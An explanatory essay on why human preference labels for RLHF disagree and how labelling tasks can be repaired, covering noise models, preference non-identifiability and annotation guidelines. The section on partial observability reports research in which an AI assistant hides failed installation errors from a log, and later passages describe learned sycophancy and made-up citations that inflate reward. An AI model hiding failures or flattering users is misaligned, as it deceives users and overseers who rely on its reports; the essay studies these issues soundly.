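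Some verdicts would change no matter which labellers a project removed. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall near the middle of the harm scale. If 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will have a majority the other way more than a quarter of the time. It would therefore be useful to compare the 17 changed verdicts with the changes that result from dropping random halves of the labellers. A changed verdict is also not necessarily better, because filtering, like other kinds of outlier removal, may discard a minority's considered view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labellers by consistency would improve a reward model.

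### Can a labelling session change the answers?

A person's answers might also shift for reasons that many labellers share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that strain and repeated exposure to distressing material change what labellers reward. Someone who has spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. The material could come from the comparisons themselves or from earlier work, such as checking content for safety. Tiredness might only make answers more careless, but it could also shift them in one direction, for example if tired people choose whichever response is easier to read.

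Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes labellers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response on those labels. The overall rate then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score gap. Training can magnify the effect. If τ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the extra gap multiplies the odds of the comforting response by exp(0.12/τ), which is 3.3 when τ is 0.1.

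If the proposal is right, a labeller's preference for comforting responses should grow with exposure, and labels should drift within sessions, especially after a run of distressing items. Labellers who work under the same conditions should shift together when those conditions change. When users describe distress, models trained on these labels should comfort them more and direct them to practical help less, but answers to neutral questions should not change in this way. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, instructions and models, would be evidence against the proposal.

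The paper does not test any of these predictions. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and outsiders rarely have records of what each labeller had seen. Its planned pilot study would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B on 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but not whether labellers' state caused any difference. A more direct test would randomly assign labellers to stressful or neutral conditions and then give them all the same comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies of this kind, subject to ethical review.

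### Is a 75% tendency a weak preference?

Statisticians can explain much of this with a random-utility model, which doesn't require a person to have a settled answer. In this model, the value a person places on each response has a fixed part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever response they value more at that moment. With a standard choice of distribution for the varying part, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time then has a weak preference for A, with a score gap of log 3, or about 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

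The reply works well when labelling brings to mind the same considerations as real use of the model. It also works for some non-attitudes. If people without an opinion choose at random, they pull the observed rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score gap but does not reverse it.

The model is less reliable as a description of what people think. If labellers choose A 75% of the time, they might all lean towards A, or half might always choose A while the rest flip coins. A repeat rate is as ambiguous as an agreement rate between labellers. The 68% mentioned at the start would result from an 80% tendency on every comparison, but also from settled answers on 36% of comparisons and coin flips on the rest.

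A random-utility model gives misleading scores when labellers without an opinion systematically favour one response. Suppose half of the labellers have no view about two responses but choose the longer one 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. The other half have real preferences, which split evenly. The longer response then wins 65% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of 0.62, although the labellers with real preferences don't favour it as a group. Randomising the order of the responses would cancel out a habit of choosing the first one, but not a habit of choosing the longer one.

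## Would a better model of human error remove these limits?

A developer who knew that half of the labellers had no view and tended to pick the longer response could allow for this, and would find that the others were evenly split. Most of the failures described so far seem to invite the same remedy, a more accurate model of how people make mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in an essay on learning human values that accuracy is not enough. His argument has three premises:

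1. A system that predicts people's judgements perfectly can only copy them, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which judgements to depart from.
2. A model of human error supplies this by marking some judgements as mistakes. In doing so, it sets a standard of correctness.
3. Predictive accuracy measures how well a model reproduces judgements. It gives no guidance about which of them are mistakes.

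A perfect model of labellers who favour length would predict that they often choose the longer response even when it is worse. To call those choices mistakes, the developer needs a view about what the labellers should have been judging.

Majority voting is consistent with the first premise, even though a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Voting also relies on an error model, which treats every departure from the consensus as a mistake, and it is more accurate than individual labellers only when that assumption is roughly true.

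Christiano also considers an easier version of the problem, with unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that even then, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was not well defined.

### One person's choices, explained in two ways

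In an essay in the same series, Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. She may not care much about the task, or she may care a lot but procrastinate.

One model of Alice's choices assumed that she pursues her goals sensibly apart from random slips, and the other allowed for procrastination. After she had waited six days, the random-slip model assigned a very high probability to the claim that finishing the paper mattered less to her than avoiding the work. The procrastination model never assigned this a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the random-slip model explained her behaviour by a high rate of slips, and its estimate of how much she cared about finishing the paper returned to roughly where it had started.

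A model can also predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly while being wrong about what they value. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors in its account of the plan would bring it below 99%. Selecting the more accurate model would then select the one with the wrong values.

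Steinhardt and Evans accept that the right explanation might predict behaviour best if the data were detailed enough, since a person working towards a goal works differently from one who enjoys the task. But they note that researchers have been wrong about this before, when language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models based on grammatical structure.

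### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward R, which scores what the person could do in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so that

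p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward R, some planner maps R to π. One such planner produces π whatever the reward is, which proves the theorem. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

Suppose a labeller chooses the longer of two equally accurate responses 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability β, this fits a labeller who values the longer response by 2 points more and has a β of 1. It fits equally well if she values the shorter response by 2 points more and has a β of −1, which means she tends to choose the response she values less. She might also value them equally and pick the longer one out of habit. The theorem still applies if we ask her which explanation is right, because her answer is also behaviour. Trusting her answer over her choices is reasonable, but it is an additional assumption.

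### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The planner in the proof is contrived, so one might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three useless explanations come close to this minimum:

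- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they do.
- At every moment, the person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always fails.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a reversed version that is about as simple. If we negate the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

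The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three useless ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and how that strength varies from case to case. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

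### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as acting rationally, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Noise models already include some of these assumptions. One is that most labellers do better than chance, which rules out the reversed explanation. Another is that each item has one true label and that certain trusted people report it, which makes it possible to count everyone else's mistakes. These assumptions may be true, but the theorem means that labels alone cannot confirm them.

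Such assumptions might come from the judgements people often share about when somebody is acting irrationally. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures and individuals. People's accounts of their own values can even change with the order of the questions. A model built on such judgements would partly reflect whom the researchers asked and how they asked.

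### How much does a slightly wrong error model matter?

A developer who accepts some normative assumptions will still get the details of human error slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how these modelling errors affect the reward that a system infers from demonstrations. It compares the assumed model of human behaviour with the true one using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

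The worst-case result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. However small the permitted difference between the assumed and true models of the person, some true model within that limit gives the inferred reward a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

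Their more encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the models

Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the squared error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The researchers found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

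A small error in the flip rate distorts the implied score gap far more when the rate is near its limit. In the earlier example, where 70% of labels favour one response, raising the flip rate from 20% to 22% increases the gap from 1.61 to 1.79. Raising it from 27% to 29% increases the gap from 2.66 to 3.71, and at 30% the gap becomes infinite.

Hong and colleagues also tested their result with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so estimates based on near-perfect play were wrong. The estimates steadily improved as the researchers made the model more like the real players.

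In this test, the researchers knew where the pad was. Their theory also assumes that the right human model and the data would together identify a single reward, so it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The divergence in the formula compares how the two models behave under the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know that reward can't calculate the divergence. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the result when its conditions don't hold could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

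### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Labellers may also judge something different from what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI assistant that installs software while its user sees only a log. After installing some drivers, the assistant can stop or try to install a second program. If the second installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the assistant can run the command in a way that hides the error.

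In the table, a visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping, and a hidden failure is 10 points worse because nobody knows to fix it. When the log shows only that the drivers are installed, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does | What the log shows | True value | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 0 | −2 |
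| Fails and shows the error | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | Drivers installed | −10 | −2 |

Ordinary preference training assumes that the user sees everything, so it learns the values in the last column and favours hiding failures. With these numbers, it would favour hiding them whenever the user's suspicion was below 50%.

Greater suspicion can cause a different problem. If the second installation is unlikely to succeed, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious user may think the resulting log hides a failure, so training favours attempting the second installation anyway and showing any error.

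Lang and colleagues prove that these are examples of a general pattern. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on what they believe happened, and that the same events always produce the same observations. Under these assumptions, if training produces a system that behaves worse than the best possible one, the system must make people overestimate it more than they would the best one, or give up real value in a way that makes people underestimate it less, or both.

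Modelling the user's beliefs sometimes solves the problem. In another of their examples, the method can recover the true values exactly if the user's beliefs are known, and small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the values. It can't do this in the hidden-error example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The user's choices therefore depend only on a weighted average of the values of succeeding with error messages off and with them on. If the user thinks there is a 20% chance that they were off, adding 4 points to the first value and subtracting 1 from the second leaves every choice the same. A system that learned the altered values could still prefer to hide errors.

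### What labellers believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this approach for systems too complex for people to evaluate fully. They describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and people watching on video thought it had succeeded. If a developer knew the viewers believed this, the viewers' approval would be good evidence that they valued grasping the ball.

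Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. The evaluator's feedback is the sum of the features' values, weighted by these strengths. Suppose an evaluator always believes an answer is as correct as it is clear. The feedback then reveals the combined value of clarity and correctness, but not the value of each. Feedback on answers that the evaluator recognises as clear but wrong would separate the two values.

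Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model can be enough if it represents every set of values and feedback that the true belief model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

Labellers' preferences also depend on what they believe a system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer route. A labeller who thinks the car drives perfectly may choose the cliff road. If the trained car is less skilled, following that preference could send it over the edge. In the paper's study with people, changing participants' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

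The damage is also limited in a simplified setting where labellers make no random errors. If a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, relative to the belief that would produce the best trained system, the loss in total reward is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the system gives to a reward one step later. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 0.5 reduces total reward by at most 5 points.

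A labeller who chooses the cliff road may value speed, be careless about safety or overestimate the car's abilities. An error model that allows only for carelessness would miss the possibility that the labeller overestimates the car. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) traces sycophancy to a similarly oversimplified model. In its analysis, a system can represent human preferences only as rewarding either agreement or honesty. If the feedback tends to favour agreement, the system predictably learns to flatter, and more feedback of the same kind would only reinforce this.

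### Error models that work where answers are known

Approximate error models can still be useful. Christiano accepts that simple ones have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave fairly rationally. In a recent example, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) train on questions that lead people into known errors of reasoning. One question describes a politically active woman named Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people choose the second option, even though it can't be more probable than the first.

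Their method asks a language model to estimate the probability D that a recorded preference reflects such a bias, then gives that comparison a Bradley–Terry reliability of

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a preference with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

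In the main experiments, the biased answer won three-quarters of the simulated comparisons. The researchers report that their method still made the trained model choose the unbiased answer more often, without harming its performance on unrelated tasks. They also say that coarse estimates of bias are enough, but that depends on how common the bias is. If the detector gives every preference a D of either 0.2 or 0.8 and classifies 80% of them correctly, the correct answers receive only 53% of the total weight at the start of training. If its accuracy were below about 78%, the biased answers would receive more weight than the correct ones.

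This method uses known answers to determine which response in each pair is the biased one and to guide the choice of k and θ. The researchers also use 20 checked examples of each bias to test whether the detector systematically points the wrong way, and reverse it if it does. A detector that is right 70% of the time would get fewer than half of 20 examples right only about 2% of the time, so even this small sample is a useful check. The check works because probability theory and the other rules behind these questions determine which answers are correct.

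### How far do such checks carry over?

If a developer can check a random sample of comparisons, the results apply to the rest of the dataset. But if only some kinds of comparison have answers that anyone can check, the sample represents only those kinds. Suppose the checkable comparisons make up 40% of the dataset and labellers are wrong on 10% of them. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on how often labellers are wrong on the other 60%. Narrowing that range requires assuming that labellers make similar mistakes on the comparisons that can be checked and those that can't.

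That assumption is more plausible for some judgements than others. Someone who misses arithmetic mistakes in short answers will probably miss them in long ones too. It is much harder to infer from how well someone checks arithmetic how well they judge career advice. Christiano draws a similar contrast between driving from one place to another, where a simple error model can work, and designing a city.

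Some judgements are hard to check only because checking takes extra work or equipment. An engineer could inspect the computer for the hidden installation error, and a second camera could show whether the robot hand was holding the ball. These checks correct false beliefs about what happened, but they don't show how much the user minds a hidden error compared with a visible one. Inspecting two accurate responses more closely also wouldn't show whether "helpful" meant thorough or brief.

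Training can also make an earlier check of the reward out of date. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward that depends both on what makes a response acceptable and on a feature that only accompanied acceptable responses in the preference data. Such a reward can predict well on that data, but training on it can make responses worse.

Suppose half of the responses in a dataset cite a source, and 80% of those are acceptable, compared with 50% of the others. Citations are then a useful sign of quality, and 65% of all responses are acceptable. If the language model learns to add a citation to every response, sometimes to a source it has made up, the share of acceptable responses might fall to 45% even as the reward model's scores rise. The developer could not detect this from the original sample and would have to check new responses from the trained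 model.

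## How can a poorly defined labelling task be repaired?

A team that asks which response is more "helpful" and gets conflicting answers could rewrite the question, let the labellers discuss it, or treat the disagreement as a finding. The right choice depends on what the labels are for, which no statistic calculated from them can determine. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can have.

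Labellers extend the designers' judgement when their job is to answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every item. They give evidence when they know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. They have authority when their choices count because of whom they represent, as a legislature's do. Coyne argues that a lone labeller has no such authority. A group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer accepts its decisions.

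| Role | What a dissenting label is | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | An error, if the designers would have answered differently | One label per item, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | A data point, which may be right | One label per item, giving reliable labellers more weight |
| Evidence about a community's views | A data point about how opinion is divided | The share of a representative sample who chose each label |
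| Authority | A vote | A fair voting rule, often majority rule |

In the two-readings example, six labellers took "helpful" to mean thorough and four took it to mean brief. If the labellers are applying the designers' judgement to new cases, one group is wrong, and the designers can say which. If they are evidence of what users want, the finding is a 60–40 split in a very small sample. If they have the authority to decide, "thorough" wins by six votes to four, though the four made no mistake.

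Some labeller roles conflict. A project that wants its labellers to represent the public undermines that aim if it removes those who disagree with its researchers. Coyne also criticises instructing labellers to judge whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity partly explains the low agreement rates in human feedback, but does not test the idea.

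Coyne recommends choosing the labellers' role separately for each quality a developer wants to train. Medical accuracy calls for experts who give evidence. Designers can decide the tone. Coyne would use the authority role to settle whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because the public has a stake in that policy even though the result itself is a fact.

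### Prescribing one reading or inviting many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which give all labellers one standard to apply, from descriptive instructions, which ask for each labeller's own view. Prescriptive instructions are suitable when labellers are meant to apply the designers' judgement to more examples, and descriptive instructions are suitable when the aim is to survey opinion.

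Three randomly assigned groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, each group with different instructions. The kappa in the table is a version for more than two labellers.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
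| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, and the two groups disagreed about similar posts. People given little guidance seem to rely on their own views.

If all labellers within a group erred at the same rate, these figures would imply an error rate of 16% with the short definition and 3% with the detailed guidelines. Because the assignment was random, one group is unlikely to have been that much more careful than the other. Most of what a noise model would count as labeller error in the short-definition group therefore came from the instructions.

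High agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a UCLA study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll conclude that labellers should rely on their ordinary understanding of concepts that are hard to define precisely. That is good advice for a survey, but a platform that must treat similar posts alike needs a rule.

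Outsiders can read and challenge written rules, but such rules are hard to write and never complete. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators and note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

### Splitting a vague criterion

A team can also replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as which response covers more of what the user asked and which is quicker to read. In the two-readings example, all ten labellers would probably agree on both. In the professional tests described at the start, experts also agreed far more often on single criteria than on whole pieces of work, although the tasks differed in other ways. Coyne cites Ivison and colleagues (2024) as confirming that labels for separate aspects outperform overall ones.

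When a question is split into several, the developer has to decide how much each answer counts. Suppose one response scores 2 points higher than another on coverage and 3 points lower on brevity. It wins only if coverage has more than 60% of the total weight. Coyne accepts that this problem remains, but replies that a single overall judgement already contains hidden weights. Who should set the weights is again a question about roles.

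### Finding the gaps before labelling starts

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (*In Search of Ambiguity*, 2022) asked online workers to look for images whose correct label was unclear under the instructions. The researchers then decided how to label some of these images and added them to the instructions as examples. They tested this on six yes-or-no tasks, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", with nine people per version.

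On the task with the lowest starting accuracy, workers were right 47.8% of the time with no examples, 59.0% with randomly chosen examples and 81.8% with ambiguous ones. On the easiest task, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 96.6%. With random examples, the majority of nine workers was usually wrong about the ambiguous images in two of the six tasks, and a Dawid–Skene model would have treated those majorities as strong evidence of the correct labels.

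The examples helped more with unclear instructions than with hard items. In one version of the dog task, accuracy rose from 62% to 98% on cartoon dogs, but only from 37% to 48% on animals similar to dogs, such as wolves and foxes. The samples were too small for significance tests.

The researchers also learned from the search that their own question was ambiguous. One worker submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", a term for small breeds, while the researchers had thought only of children's toys.

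A pilot can also show what kind of repair would help. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two people judged whether fact-checking notes applied to new posts, and agreed on 74.2% of 186 pairs. Of their 48 disagreements, 13 came from reading or attention errors, 14 from uncertainty about whether the post made a factual claim at all, and 21 from differences of interpretation or background knowledge. Correcting the reading and attention errors would have raised agreement to only 81%, while also adding a rule that settled what counts as a factual claim would have raised it to 89%.

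Agreement may rise during a pilot because the guidelines have improved or because the labellers have learned each other's habits. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two experienced teachers labelled three batches and revised the guidelines between batches. Agreement on one kind of label rose markedly after they rewrote the relevant section, but they also discussed their disagreements, so either explanation could apply. Giving a new labeller only the written guidelines would better test whether the rewrite helped.

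### Letting labellers discuss

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked people who disagreed about how to label a text to discuss it in writing in small groups. Each person then privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". In one task, people looked for sarcasm in product reviews without a formal definition of it. In the other, they used official guidelines to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

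Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed a fuzzy definition, personal taste or contradictory evidence. Other things being equal, the odds of agreement were about a quarter as high when everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition as when nobody did, and about a ninth as high when everyone blamed personal taste. But people gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have chosen them to explain why it had failed.

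On 25 sentences with known answers, people were more accurate after discussion. Seeing others' votes without discussion made no detectable difference. However, the accuracy score left out cases people marked "irresolvable", so part of the gain may come from dropping hard cases.

Discussion is slow. The procedure took four sessions of about 15 minutes, and the researchers had to exclude 26% of the groups because people dropped out. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study by Drapeau and colleagues in which, on a fixed budget, collecting more labels improved accuracy more than collecting written justifications did. But more labels would not clarify a vague definition.

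A team can save money by discussing only the items that need it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured how unsure each person was about an item separately from how much people disagreed. They added context to items that left individuals unsure, and used discussion to write new guidelines for items that divided the group. When people rated the toxicity of comments, context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of items, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. Adding context to every item raised disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because people who had been unsure formed firm but different opinions.

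### Allowing "tie" and "cannot tell"

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that disagreement can mean the available labels are too limited. In a preference comparison, a "tie" option lets labellers say that two responses are equally good, and a "cannot tell" option lets them say they lack the information or expertise to judge.

A tie option helps to show whether labellers have no preference or actually disagree. Suppose labellers agree on 30% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, which gives 65% agreement. If they can record ties, they may agree on nearly everything. If the low agreement instead comes from labellers firmly interpreting "helpful" in two different ways, hardly anyone will choose "tie" and agreement will barely change.

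A "cannot tell" option prevents some guesses but complicates reliability estimates. A labeller who is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the items and 55% on the hard half has an overall accuracy of 75%. If they choose "cannot tell" for the whole hard half, their measured accuracy is 95%. A Dawid–Skene model that ignores "cannot tell" responses would rate them above an equally skilled colleague who labelled everything.

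Evidence on these options is thin. Schaekermann and colleagues included "irresolvable" to reduce pressure to agree, but did not test its effect separately.

### Keeping the disagreement

When labels are survey answers or votes, a model can learn the distribution instead of a single answer. If a share q of labellers consider a comment harmful and the model predicts a share p, a suitable loss is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

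which is smallest when p equals q. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead predicts each labeller's answer, using one network with a shared representation of the text. Adding up these predictions gives an estimate for any group of labellers.

Measuring a distribution takes many labels. If 30% of a population consider a comment harmful, an estimate from ten labellers has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues say a representative distribution requires dozens or even hundreds of labellers per item. They also warn that descriptive instructions make it hard to tell a careless answer from an unusual opinion.

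A system that learns the distribution may still have to give one answer. Suppose a filter must show or hide a comment, and showing it harms each person who objects k times as much as hiding it harms each person who doesn't. Hiding does less total harm when more than 1/(1 + k) of people object. This threshold depends on k, which the labels don't determine, and is 50% if k is 1 and 20% if k is 4.

They also don't determine how much each group should count. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population and 20% of its members object, while 90% of the remaining population objects. Then 34% of everyone objects. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the figure to 55%, which reverses the decision under majority rule.

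Xu and colleagues suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. This keeps a record of the disagreement, although someone still has to choose the ruling. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the choice by asking whether the user wants a short answer or a detailed one.

### What to do about 65% agreement

Suppose a team has two labels for each of 200 comparisons, and the labels match on 130 of them. As with the 73% rate in earlier examples, slips, coin flips or conflicting readings could each produce this result. The checks below begin with those that take the least work.

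1. Decide what the labels are for, one quality at a time. If they are votes or survey answers, 65% is a finding, and the team should recruit a representative sample instead of trying to raise agreement. If they have an intended answer, whoever sets the standard should label about 50 of the comparisons without seeing the others' choices. If that person can't do it consistently, labellers can't be expected to either.

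2. Return the 70 disputed comparisons to the labellers, mixed with some undisputed ones, and ask for reasons. If correcting slips resolves 50 disputes, agreement rises to 90% and the instructions are probably adequate. If it resolves only 15, agreement rises to 72.5%, and something else is wrong. The team should also check whether agreement has changed over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), confusion between "negative" and "neutral" was stable across batches, which the researchers attribute to real ambiguity in Setswana political language. A later rise in confusion between all the labels pointed to problems with the labelling process.

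3. Add "tie" and "cannot tell" on a new sample. Many ties suggest that the responses are about equally good. Many "cannot tell" answers call for more context or expertise on those items. If labellers rarely use either option, they probably have firm views that conflict.

4. Run the wording experiment described earlier, giving a random half of the labellers the old instructions and the other half a precise definition or a set of narrower questions. Detecting a rise from 65% to 75% takes roughly 330 comparisons per version, with two labels each. If agreement rises, the team should compare the new labels with those from step 1, because labellers may be applying the wrong rule consistently. If agreement hardly changes, the wording was not the main problem, and the team should go on to step 5.

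5. Have small groups discuss the cases that remain in dispute. When they reach agreement for good reasons, add the case to the guidelines and test the new version on people who took no part. When they don't, the designers must choose an answer or keep the distribution.

6. Fit a noise model once each item has an intended answer and the remaining disagreements look like slips or difficulty. The model needs labels from before any discussion, since people who have talked no longer err independently. It also needs the labeller codes and repeated labels that most public datasets lack, and some trusted labels to check for shared errors. If the same people still side together on many items, the team should return to step 4 before treating either side as unreliable.
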